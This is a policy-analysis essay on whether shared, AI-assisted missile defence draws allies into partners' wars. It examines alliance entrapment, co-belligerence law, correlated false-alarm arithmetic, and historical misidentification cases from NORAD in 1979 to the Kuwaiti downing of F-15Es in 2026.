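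The strongest argument against worries about entanglement is that staying outside may leave a state with less choice. A country without the shared picture is free to decide, but it may learn of a missile too late for its decision to matter. A partner may also act without it. In January 2026 the US ambassador to Canada, Pete Hoekstra, said that NORAD "would have to be altered" if Canada dropped its planned purchase of American F-35 fighters. According to Indian Defense News' *US Threatens Incursion Into Canadian Airspace If F-35 Stealth Jet Deal Fails* (2026), he suggested that the United States might buy more F-35s itself and fly them in Canadian airspace more often. Canada would then have lost some control over its airspace by choosing its aircraft independently.

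Hoekstra was trying to influence a purchase, so his warning may overstate what Washington would do. It also illustrates the problem, because Canada's dependence on NORAD gave him something to threaten. The argument for joining is most convincing for a country like Canada, which has one powerful neighbour and no comparable partner nearby. Denmark has more options. Trabucco and Larsen advise it to use NATO systems and adapted commercial models that it can also run for purely national operations, and to develop AI for its headquarters with its Nordic neighbours. Denmark would still depend on allies, but no single ally could withdraw everything at once.

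## Can shared missile defence draw a state into a partner's war?

A state that relies on an ally's radars and interceptors has reason to fear that the ally might not help in a missile attack (abandonment), and also that the ally might start a war and pull it in (entrapment). Snyder (1984) argued in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* that reducing one danger tends to increase the other. For example, if Japan firmly backs the United States in a crisis over Taiwan, Washington has more reason to stand by Japan later, but Japan is also more likely to end up fighting over Taiwan. Keeping its distance would lower that risk but weaken Japan's claim on American help.

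Promises between allies have a similar problem. Snyder noted that a firm, explicit promise deters an adversary better, while a vague one gives a state more leverage over its ally. A shared missile defence network is closer to a firm promise, because a state will find it hard to be vague about a radar on an ally's soil or a data link that runs day and night. Both also start helping to track an attack before any minister has decided whether to take part.

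### How often allies pull each other into wars

Many scholars use "entanglement" for cases where an alliance brings a state into a war, and keep "entrapment" for those where an ally's aggressive behaviour was the cause. Tongfi Kim's 2011 article, *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States*, draws this distinction and finds that entrapment in this narrower sense is rare. Here, "entrapment" covers both.

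Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, examined how far alliance commitments had driven American military conflicts since 1948. Over 65 years, with more than 60 allies, the United States had only five conflicts that alliances may have drawn it into: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in these five, American leaders had other motives or limited their support. Beckley also found at least four cases in which alliances held the United States back, and seven in which it restrained an ally or went back on a commitment. The loopholes that American officials write into their treaties partly explain this record.

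Lind (2016), in *Article Review 52*, objected that this result depends on a narrow definition. Beckley searched 188 disputes for those in which an alliance made American leaders depart from the national interest, and found 18, which together made up the five conflicts. But leaders can come to see keeping promises to allies as a national interest in itself. In 1950, American officials wanted to fight in Korea partly because backing down would have hurt their credibility in Western Europe and Japan. Lind suggests that the Berlin crises and the Cuban missile crisis might belong on the list for the same reason. A low count would then not be very reassuring, because the exceptions would include the worst American wars of the Cold War and the crises that came closest to nuclear war.

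A later research review by RAND, a US policy institute, takes a position between these two. *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* (Priebe, Rooney and colleagues, 2021) concluded that alliance pressures contributed to American involvement in Korea, Vietnam and Libya, and in two Taiwan Strait crises, but were never the only cause. It identified no war that the United States had fought because its promise of support had emboldened a reckless partner.

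All three studies concern the United States, the strongest member of every alliance it joins. A small state that hosts American radars has less power to write loopholes into a treaty or restrain its partner, although Lind points out that Japan long feared being drawn into American wars and still stayed out of them. The leaders in these cases also usually had days or months to decide. The studies are therefore good evidence that treaties seldom force a great power into war, but weaker evidence about whether a small host with a few minutes' warning could be drawn in.

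### Why missile defence reassures some allies and alarms others

American governments of both parties have said that missile defence strengthens alliances. Watts (2020), in *A Double-Edged Sword*, tested this claim against the reactions of Japan, South Korea and NATO's European members, and found it only sometimes true. An ally's reaction depended on whether it saw the same threat, whether the defence made it more or less vulnerable compared with the United States, and what else Washington was doing to show its commitment.

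Allies reacted differently to Sentinel, a system the United States announced in 1967 to protect its own territory, but not theirs, against a few Chinese missiles. Japanese officials welcomed it, because they too worried about China and because American officials had briefed them in surprising detail. They thought a less vulnerable America would be more willing to defend Japan, though one vice-minister added that repeated assurances mattered more than the system itself. Many European governments thought Washington was exaggerating the Chinese threat, and most heard about the plan only days before the announcement. They worried that if both superpowers built shields, Europe would be left exposed between them and the Americans might care less about what happened there.

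Later systems also protected allies and connected their sensors, and the allies' worries shifted to being drawn into a partner's war. When Japan announced its own missile defences in 2003, it insisted that they would protect only Japan and would act on information from Japanese sensors, because it feared that a network would draw it into a war over Korea or Taiwan. By 2016, after years of North Korean and Chinese missile development, its government wanted to share data with American forces in real time. South Korea began developing a separate national system in 2006, partly to avoid depending on Japanese sensors or helping to defend Japan. China gave it another reason for caution by imposing unofficial economic sanctions on it for accepting an American THAAD battery, whose radar Beijing believed could help defend the United States against Chinese missiles.

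NATO's European members were at first alarmed by American missile defence plans but later supported them. In 2006 the Bush administration proposed interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic against future Iranian intercontinental missiles. The plan would not have protected the NATO members nearest Iran, and Washington negotiated it with the two host countries instead of with the whole alliance. The Obama administration replaced it with ships and land sites designed to protect Europe from shorter-range missiles, and in 2010 NATO's leaders agreed to build an alliance defence around them.

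Watts's cases suggest that missile defence for the American homeland tends to raise allies' fears of abandonment, while a shared regional network can ease those fears but raise fears of entrapment. Golden Dome could raise both fears if it uses allied data to protect the United States. However, the explanation rests on only five cases, and its three factors could easily account for almost any reaction afterwards. None of the systems used AI to recommend a shot, so the cases show how allies react to dependence in general, not to AI in particular.

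### Entrapment at machine speed

A newer argument is that automation could remove the time allies have had to restrain each other. *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), by the independent researcher Burak Oktenli in Global Security Review, warns of "entrapment at machine speed", in which an ally's autonomous system opens fire under that ally's rules and the United States inherits an escalation before the two governments can talk. The article is a short opinion piece and gives no example of this happening. Missile defence is not its main subject, and it begins with naval exercises in which Australia, Britain and the United States tested about thirty autonomous systems, including an attack drone. The argument applies to interception only if four things are true.

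The machine must be able to fire without a person's approval. This is realistic, since Golden Dome's planned automation setting would allow it.

For automated missile defence to draw a state into a partner's war, the allies must have no chance to consult before an interceptor is fired. This is true of most missile attacks, with or without AI, because a human battery commander with three minutes left would not have time to call Washington. Automation does remove a last chance for human judgement, because an officer might notice that a launch looked like a test and hold fire, while software would apply its preset rule.

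The argument also requires that the shot commit the ally's partners to further force, and this part is weak. An interceptor that hits a missile usually kills nobody on the attacker's side and does not touch the attacker's territory. No general rule obliges one ally to go to war because another has shot down a missile. Even after an armed attack on a NATO member, the alliance's treaty leaves each of the others to take the action it "deems necessary". Any pressure on the partners to go to war comes from the original attack, and a successful interception can relieve it. Watts cites the view that American Patriot batteries helped to restrain Israel from retaliating against Iraq in 1991, although the physicist Ted Postol considered some of the political benefits of missile defence in that war a lucky accident.

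There are two exceptions. An interceptor could hit a crewed aircraft by mistake and start a fight that nobody chose. The argument is also much stronger if the same network can order strikes on launchers, because bombing another country's territory is more likely to provoke retaliation than stopping its missile. Oktenli's example of an allied attack drone falls under this second exception.

Finally, the adversary must hold the partners responsible for what one of them did, which the allies cannot control. A state whose radar guided the interceptor might consider itself uninvolved, while the attacker sees a radar helping to defeat its missiles. Shared defence is therefore more likely to draw a state into a war through the enemy's retaliation than through any duty to its ally. This puts a small host state near the attacker in more danger than the United States, the country Oktenli worries about.

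### What the April 2024 defence of Israel committed its partners to

Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 is a good test case because Israel's partners had not chosen the conflict. Iran was retaliating for an Israeli strike on 1 April that killed senior Iranian officers at a diplomatic compound in Damascus. McFeely and colleagues describe what each state reportedly did, and the table adds what their governments said publicly at the time.

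| State | Reported part in the defence | Public position |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Shot down most of the nearly 300 drones and missiles | Announced its own success and its partners' help |
| United States | Shot down more than 80 drones and at least six ballistic missiles | Confirmed its part, but said it would not join an Israeli counterattack |
| United Kingdom | Fighters shot down drones | Confirmed shooting down "a number of" drones |
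| France | Fighters shot down drones | Said its aircraft acted at Jordan's request, after a violation of Jordanian airspace |
| Jordan | Fighters shot down drones | Said it had intercepted objects in its airspace to protect its own people |
| Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Shared intelligence about the attack before it began | Did not publicly claim a part |

American officers coordinated the defence from the air operations centre in Qatar and centres in the United States. The Arab states also contributed radar tracks and permission to fly through their airspace, but McFeely and colleagues do not say which country supplied what.

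Leaked US military presentations, reported in ICIJ's *Arab states deepened military ties with Israel while denouncing Gaza war* (2025), show that an air defence partnership lay behind this cooperation. US Central Command had brought Israel and six Arab states (Bahrain, Egypt, Jordan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) into it. Six of the seven received a partial picture of the region's airspace through American systems, and two fed in their own radar data. The documents stated that the partnership "does not form a new alliance" and that members would keep the meetings confidential. Secrecy let Arab governments help intercept Iranian missiles without having to defend the policy at home during the war in Gaza.

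On 19 April Israel struck a target near the Iranian city of Isfahan, and none of its partners joined in. Several states had used force to stop the earlier attack, but they all remained free to refuse to take part in the strike. Jordan ran the greatest risk. Iran's Fars news agency had quoted a military source warning that Jordan could become the next target if it intervened, but no attack on Jordan followed.

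The circumstances made it easier for the partners to stop there. Iran had given notice of its attack, the damage was small, and Washington had days to urge restraint before Israel responded. If missiles had killed hundreds of people in Tel Aviv, the partners would have faced a much harder choice. There is also no sign that an AI system chose what to intercept or drew any state into the conflict.

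### The Gulf states in the 2026 Iran war

When Israel and the United States attacked Iran in late February 2026, the Gulf states had far less success in staying out. Saudi Arabia had told Iran a month earlier that it would not let anyone use its territory or airspace for an attack. The United Arab Emirates and Kuwait made similar promises (Kudrin, 2026, *The U.S.-Iran War*). Iran fired on them anyway, hitting American bases in the region but also airports, hotels, oil facilities and a desalination plant.

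It is unclear whether the Gulf governments kept their promises. Gause's *American Bases in the Gulf* (2026) says they all refused to let American forces launch attacks from their soil, though they allowed other uses such as refuelling. Combined Strategic Analysis Group's *Calculated Restraint* (2026), a paper by international officers attached to US Central Command, says instead that American forces used Gulf airspace and in some cases launched from bases in the region. The officers work close to the operations but wrote in a personal capacity, and their paper names no base or date. The governments may have refused at first and agreed later, or allowed only some kinds of mission.

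Gause doubts that the bases drew Iran's fire. He argues that Iran wanted to hurt the world economy enough to make Washington stop, and that Gulf oil and gas were the obvious targets with or without American troops nearby. He also notes that the bases seemed to deter attacks for most of the past thirty years. This explains the strikes on hotels and energy plants reasonably well, but it fits the previous year less well. In June 2025, after American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, Iran's only retaliation in the Gulf was a missile volley at the American base in Qatar. Hosting a base may therefore make a state a target in a limited exchange, while in a war for the Iranian government's survival, a state's oil may be enough to make it one.

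Sharing data seems to have made less difference to who came under attack. According to the Jerusalem Post, Iran targeted the United Arab Emirates, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Jordan, Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, Oman and Iraq. In the leaked documents, Kuwait and Oman were only "potential partners" in the air defence network, yet Iran attacked both. Egypt was a full partner but is not on the newspaper's list. This comparison is only suggestive, because Egypt is farther away and has no large American base, and Kuwait may have joined the network by 2026. Even so, Iran probably did not choose its targets by who shared radar data.

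The network helped the Gulf states defend themselves. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that the combined defences intercepted more than 6,000 drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles. He did not say in that statement how many got through, so a success rate can't be calculated from these figures. JBizNews' *CENTCOM regional cooperation stopped 6,000 drones, 1,500 ballistic missiles in Iran war* quotes Cooper as saying that American soldiers worked inside partners' Patriot units, where they passed on warnings and helped prevent two batteries from firing at the same target. Israel went further and sent the United Arab Emirates an Iron Dome battery with Israeli troops to operate it, according to Axios' *Israel sent "Iron Dome" system and troops to UAE during Iran war* (2026). This probably saved lives, but it also made it harder for the Emirates to appear uninvolved in the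 war.

Some Gulf states then appear to have joined the fighting in secret. Schmitt and Nereim cite current and former American officials in *Saudi Arabia and UAE carried out secret attacks in Iran*, who said that the two countries had separately struck Iran in retaliation for Iranian attacks. i24NEWS's *UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran* summarises a Wall Street Journal report of dozens of Emirati strikes, coordinated with the United States and Israel, that began in the first days of the war. The reports rely on anonymous sources and do not establish whether the Emirates acted mainly for themselves or as part of a joint campaign. In May the analyst H.A. Hellyer told The Wall Street Journal that the Emirates had not confirmed any strikes and had made clear that they did not want the war.

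If the reports are right, this was entrapment in the wider sense, since both countries ended up fighting in a war they had tried to avoid. Their governments decided to hit back after Iran attacked them; no treaty or automatic engagement brought them into the war. Other hosts decided differently. Oman's foreign minister wrote that it was "not America's war" and blamed Israel for drawing Washington in, according to Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabia and UAE inch closer to US-Israeli war on Iran*. The Gulf states thus had some choice in how to respond, but very little control over whether Iran would attack them.

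The Gulf states also feared abandonment. The Combined Strategic Analysis Group officers think that in a large attack American defences would probably protect US forces first, Israel second and the Gulf states last. Middle East Eye reported that Washington had been unable to replace the interceptors the Gulf states had used. The April ceasefire also made them worry that Washington and Tehran would settle the war without them. In July, Iran attacked American partners in the Gulf again after new American strikes. Snyder's dilemma usually presents a choice between a greater risk of entrapment and a greater risk of abandonment, but the Gulf states faced a good deal of both because they depended on a partner whose war they could neither prevent nor end.

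Their dependence also seems to have grown as they came under attack. Fox News' *Iran backlash forces Gulf allies toward Washington* reports that Saudi Arabia opened an air base at Taif to American forces after Iranian attacks. A government under bombardment has a strong reason to move closer to the partner that supplies its interceptors, even if it blames that partner for the bombardment.

### When sharing data makes a state a party to the war

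International law draws at least three separate lines between staying out of a war and joining it. The law of neutrality concerns whether a state has kept its territory and resources out of the fighting. The law on the use of force concerns whether it has helped with an unlawful attack, and whether the victim may use force in response. Under the law of armed conflict, the question is whether it has become a party to the conflict, in which case its armed forces and other military objectives become lawful targets.

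Hosting a foreign base does not by itself make a state a party to an armed conflict. Redaelli and Bultrini (2026), in *Gulf States and Iran*, consider a host that lets the United States launch strikes on Iran from its soil. If the campaign is an unlawful act of aggression, as their analysis supposes, the host commits aggression too, and Iran may have a right to strike the base in self-defence. Yet on the orthodox view the host is still not a party to the conflict, because its own forces have not used force. An expert mission of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe reached this conclusion about Belarus in 2022, although Russia had invaded Ukraine partly from Belarusian territory.

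Other lawyers would set a lower threshold for becoming a party to the war. The International Committee of the Red Cross asks whether a state's support directly affects the enemy's ability to fight and forms part of the combined military operation. Intelligence that a partner uses immediately in an attack could meet this test, though supplying equipment or training normally would not. Lottaz, in *Gulf Limbo*, goes further and argues that Gulf states hosting bases for American strikes are already co-belligerents. According to The New Arab's *Why Iran cannot legally justify its attacks*, the prevailing view is that hosting such bases does not make a state a co-belligerent, at least if it neither authorised nor helped with the operations.

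The table applies the orthodox view and the Red Cross approach to missile defence data. The entries are inferences from the general tests, because neither was written with shared radar tracks in mind.

| What the state supplies | Party on the orthodox view? | Party on the Red Cross approach? |
|---|---|---|
| Launch warnings that send people to shelter | No | Very unlikely |
| Tracks that guide a partner's interceptor | No, unless its own forces also use force | Disputable, since the data defeats an attack but may also protect forces carrying out strikes |
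| A launcher's location, which a partner bombs at once | Probably not | Quite possibly |
| Officers who help to choose targets and plan strikes | Disputed | Likely |

The hardest case for an allied network is an interception that defends a neutral state and also gives its partner a military benefit. A neutral state may defend its own territory without losing its neutrality. But Kudrin points out that if Qatar shoots down a missile heading for the American base there, it may save refuelling aircraft that support strikes on Iran. Early warning can likewise help a partner sustain an air campaign. Lawyers have no agreed test for when such help amounts to taking part in the war.

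Lawyers also disagree about how much neutrality law still matters. Under the Hague rules of 1907, a neutral host must stop a country at war from using the host's territory, including installations built there in peacetime. Under some modern manuals, the other side may use force to end a serious violation if it has no feasible alternative. But according to the British military's legal manual, the UN Charter has largely superseded the traditional law. A host could therefore breach its neutrality without giving the other side a lawful reason to bomb it.

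AI could make these distinctions harder to apply, because a missile track can be used for attack as well as defence. The calculation that predicts where a ballistic missile will land can also be run backwards to estimate where it was launched. Suppose State B shares its radar data so that State C can intercept missiles. C's targeting software might use the same data to locate the launcher and recommend an airstrike within minutes. B would then have supplied intelligence for an immediate attack, although no officer in B had decided to do so.

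B's responsibility for helping with an unlawful strike would depend partly on what it knew. According to Kudrin, scholars generally require actual knowledge and a meaningful contribution, so a government that never learned how C used its data might escape responsibility. It would have more trouble claiming ignorance if its officers could see the airstrike recommendations on a shared screen. Redaelli and Bultrini also suggest that a state that gains influence over particular strikes by connecting its command systems to a partner's may share responsibility for directing them. Giving allies a joint say over targets would reduce command entanglement, but it could also make each ally responsible for the others' strikes.

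## Do AI aids make false alarms and mistaken shots rarer?

A false alarm is a warning of an attack that is not happening. A mistaken shot hits something the defender did not mean to destroy, usually a friendly or civilian aircraft. AI could reduce both by sorting sensor data more accurately than older software, but governments have published no error rates to show whether it has. Analysts can estimate how accurate a warning system needs to be from how rarely attacks happen. Most past accidents involved older automation or people under pressure, so they suggest where AI might help but cannot show how well it works.

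### How much one alarm means

Attacks are so rare that most alarms are false, even from a very accurate system. Suppose a real attack occurs in 1 of every 10,000 alert periods. A satellite warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 quiet periods. These inputs are illustrative, since governments keep the real ones secret. Over 10 million periods:

- An attack occurs in 1,000 periods, and the system detects 990 of them.
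- The other 9,999,000 periods are quiet, and the system gives a false alarm in 9,999 of them.
- The system therefore gives 10,989 alarms, and 990 of them are real, which is 9 per cent.

If a radar system is just as accurate and its errors are independent of the satellite system's, both systems give an alarm in 980 of the real attacks but in only about 10 of the quiet periods. When both do, the chance of a real attack is 980 in 990, or 99 per cent.

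Knowing that the radar has detected nothing is just as useful. If the satellite system gives an alarm but the radar does not, even though any missiles should be in the radar's view, the chance of a real attack falls to about 0.1 per cent. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, a memo to President Carter's national security adviser, reasoned this way about a computer error at an American radar. The radar was one of the last sensors in the warning sequence, so an attack was very unlikely if the earlier sensors had detected nothing.

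The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If leaders in a crisis put the chance at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, the same single alarm means a 91 per cent chance of attack. The whole increase comes from the leaders' own estimate, which may be little more than a guess, because the sensor is no more accurate than before.

### When two systems share a fault

Suppose instead that a shared fault makes the radar system repeat half of the satellite system's false alarms, perhaps because both run software that mistakes the same kind of interference for a missile. Both systems still detect the same 980 real attacks, but they now share about 5,000 false alarms instead of 10. When both give an alarm, the chance of a real attack is therefore only 16 per cent (980 in about 5,980).

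| Share of the satellite system's false alarms that a shared fault repeats | Chance that two alarms mean a real attack |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 50% | 16% |
| All | 9% |

Even a small overlap in the two systems' false alarms makes their agreement much less reliable. If the radar system repeats only one in ten of the satellite system's false alarms, the chance that an attack is real when both sound an alarm is no better than even.

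This matters for allies that adopt common software. If they replaced both older systems with versions of one learned model that gave a tenth as many false alarms, a single alarm would mean a 50 per cent chance of attack instead of 9 per cent. But if half of the remaining false alarms coincided because the model is the same, two alarms would mean only a 66 per cent chance. Two alarms from the older systems meant a 99 per cent chance, because their errors were independent, though more frequent. An officer who was used to trusting two matching alarms would be wrong much more often with the new systems.

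Allies' systems can make the same errors even if their software differs, for instance if their models learned from the same data. One system's label can also influence another's. If an American system marks a track "hostile", Canadian software might use that label as an input and mark the track "hostile" too. An American officer might then take the Canadian label as confirmation, even though it was based on the American one. A state therefore needs to know how often the two systems are wrong at the same time, as well as how often each is wrong, to judge how much weight to give an ally's agreement.

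### The NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980

American warning officers regularly had to judge doubtful detections. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 at which officers evaluated a possible threat to North America. Only four led to a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior commanders. One of the four concerned real missiles that the Soviet Union had launched for training. No case had ever reached the next level, which would have included the president.

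Even an alarm that officers soon dismissed could be frightening. On 3 October 1979, a falling rocket body set off a false radar warning of a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Colonel Odom was called at four in the morning and later said the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

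The best-known American false alarm came on 9 November 1979, when data from a simulated mass attack entered NORAD's live warning computers. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD sent up ten fighters and that the president's airborne command post took off without him. It also quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, later US defence secretary, which says the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter when he learned that other warning systems had detected no launches.

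Accounts of what caused the NORAD false alarm differ. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion. It says test software somehow fed the simulation into the live display, and NORAD could not reproduce the failure. Either way, engineers were handling test data on a live system. NORAD then built a separate test site for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

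AI might have made the November alarm worse. Engineers had designed the test data to look like an attack, so a model that used only the pattern would probably have classified it as a real one. The test data might also have closely resembled the simulated attacks that developers use to train such models. A simple check of whether any satellite or radar had detected a missile would have exposed the mistake without AI.

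A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly tested its lines to other command posts by sending messages that normally reported zero missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bomber force, showed two missiles from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The fault returned on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the crews started their engines again.

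Officers recognised the 3 June error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers on the displays differed between command posts and did not follow the pattern of a real attack. Strategic Air Command could check the warning itself because it received data on submarine missiles directly from the satellites and radars as well as through NORAD. Afterwards, under most conditions, its duty officers had to compare the two sources before sending crews to their aircraft.

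AI could have flagged the implausible numbers, but so could ordinary software. NORAD added error-checking code that showed whether a message had changed in transit, and a display of what it was sending. If a shared AI picture had given every command post the same wrong number, officers would have lost one clue to the fault, the difference between their displays. In 1985 GAO criticised NORAD and other commands because their computers did not process data identically. Such differences cause confusion in normal work but can also expose a fault.

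The faulty equipment also prepared messages for Canada's military headquarters in Ottawa, according to Hart and Goldwater, so one fault could have misled both allies. They concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly. But they described an air of confusion afterwards and asked whether officers could have handled a real attack that began amid false data.

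The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured, arguing that officers might have gone further if the false alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. The arithmetic supports his argument, since the same alarm looks much more credible in a crisis. The 1979 and 1980 cases therefore show that people can catch a machine's errors in peacetime, when they have independent sensors and reason to doubt an attack, but they are weaker evidence that people would do so in a crisis.

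### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. The satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Lieutenant-Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, checked for visual confirmation of a launch, judged the alarm false and reported this to his superiors.

In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) describes several steps that still separated the 1983 false alarm from a Soviet launch, though popular accounts say Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Soviet leaders would first have had to issue a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then normally have waited for proof of an attack, usually nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The alarm was still dangerous, because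 an event of this kind could start the process, and relations with the United States were very tense that autumn. Podvig also warns that the Soviet record is incomplete and relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

This is the nuclear case that best supports using AI. Satellites record sunlight on clouds every day, so engineers would have plenty of examples for training a model to tell glare from a rocket's exhaust. But the false alarm depended on an unusual alignment of the sun, the clouds and the satellite. If the training data did not include that alignment, the model might have made the same mistake. Engineers could retrain it afterwards, but that would not protect against the next unfamiliar pattern.

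### The Patriot battery and the British Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado as it returned to base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found several causes.

The first mistake was that the Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. It showed the Tornado coming straight at the battery. Its classification rules were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The inquiry said the rules should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

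The identification equipment should have prevented the shot. Military aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which replies to a coded radio signal. The Tornado's IFF did not reply, probably because its power supply had failed, and the cockpit gave the crew no warning. The battery could also have used a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all the coalition's aircraft carried, but nobody had loaded the codes for it.

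Training made the crew more likely to fire. The US Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats but had little practice at spotting false alarms. The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. According to a separate US Central Command report cited by the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal, the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks.

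The battery was also working "autonomously", by which the inquiry meant that it was operating apart from its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The crew approved the computer's mistake and launched the missile themselves. Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges*, a post on a Norwegian air defence blog, says that the Patriot "engaged autonomously", which could be misread to mean that no person was involved.

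A learned classifier might have avoided the first error. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, asks how a system that measured speed, height and angle of descent could mistake one of a pair of aircraft for a missile. A model trained on both fighters and missiles might have combined these measurements instead of applying a few broad rules. But it could not have supplied the missing codes or the link to headquarters. It might also have learned to rely too heavily on IFF. If nearly every friendly aircraft in the training data replied, the model could treat a broken transponder as strong evidence of an enemy.

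Another Patriot mistake, less than two weeks later, looks much like the shared fault in the arithmetic. On 2 April 2003 a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Norsk Luftvern, a blog that is too weak a source to settle the details, two batteries had separately mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile, and the command centre grew more confident because their reports agreed. If that account is right, the matching reports came from two batteries of the same type and were much weaker evidence than two independent reports would have been.

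The Tornado case is more relevant to allied AI than the nuclear alarms are, because it involved two allies, software that classified a track, and a crew with a minute to decide. But the software followed handwritten rules, so the case is better evidence of how allies set up and use a classifier than of how often a machine-learning one would be wrong.

### Tower 22

A defence can also fail by missing a real threat. On 28 January 2024 a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and injuring more than 40. Flying's *Report Cites Drone Mix-Up in Attack That Killed 3 Soldiers* relayed early reports that the drone had been mistaken for an American one returning to the base.

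Stars and Stripes (2025), a newspaper for the US military, described a more detailed account from the Army's investigation. Just after 4 a.m. the base learned that a militia-linked Telegram channel had posted about a drone attack. At about 5:31 an unknown object appeared on the operations centre's screen, approaching from the south. The watch team was using its camera to follow the American drone as it came in to land. About four minutes later, soldiers heard the attacking drone.

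Gopalaswamy and Dant count Tower 22 among failures that happened after detection. The sensors had picked up the drone, as they say, but better decisions alone might not have stopped it. The base's only defences against drones were electronic systems that disable or divert them, according to *Report reveals failures behind attack on U.S. base in Jordan*, a Washington Post article reprinted by Ammon News. The Army had turned down a request for an air defence system. Responsible Statecraft adds that the base may also have been refused better radar.

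The Iran Times' *Drone Attack That Killed 3 US Troops in Jordan* (2025) reports that investigators judged the attack most likely preventable and blamed failures ranging from complacency to negligence. The Army withheld more than half of its report, which is over 4,500 pages long, so outsiders cannot fully compare the crew's mistakes with the shortage of equipment. An Army official later said that the systems in a layered defence must be able to work together, according to Defense Daily's *Army Taking Command And Control, Training, And Education Lessons*.

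An AI aid could probably have helped more at Tower 22 than in any of the other cases. Software could have kept the friendly drone and the unknown object as separate tracks, linked the unknown one to the Telegram warning and sounded a louder alarm. Four minutes is long enough for soldiers to take cover, even if they cannot shoot the drone down. But an aid could also have merged the two tracks and labelled the attacking drone as friendly. Software that hides doubtful tracks to reduce a busy crew's workload would also have been dangerous here, because reducing false alarms often means missing more attacks.

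### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters in the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said Kuwaiti air defences had fired on the jets by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti 'friendly fire', crews eject* (Jennings, 2026) noted that neither government had said which Kuwaiti unit fired.

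Later reports suggest that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the three US F-15Es. People familiar with the incident told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one F/A-18 was probably responsible and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a single F/A-18 may have fired three missiles as Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace.

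The cause is still unclear. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot should first check an aircraft's IFF reply, then identify it by sight if there is no friendly reply. It is not known whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. Kuwaiti forces were also tense, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Congressional Research Service data listed all three aircraft as lost to friendly fire. By early December neither government appeared to have published a final investigation.

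None of these accounts mentions AI, so there is no basis for blaming it. It is also unclear how much of the coalition's air picture Kuwait's pilots could see. If the F/A-18 pilot had no link to it, a shared display of friendly aircraft, which older software can provide, might have prevented the shots. AI could have added a warning that the targets were flying much faster than a typical Iranian drone, or that their route matched an American patrol.

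A shared classifier could also have spread the error. If one pilot did fire all three missiles, the pilot probably made a single misjudgement and applied it to three similar aircraft. A model that mislabelled one F-15E would probably mislabel the others for the same reason, and a coalition network could pass those labels to every fighter and battery in the area.

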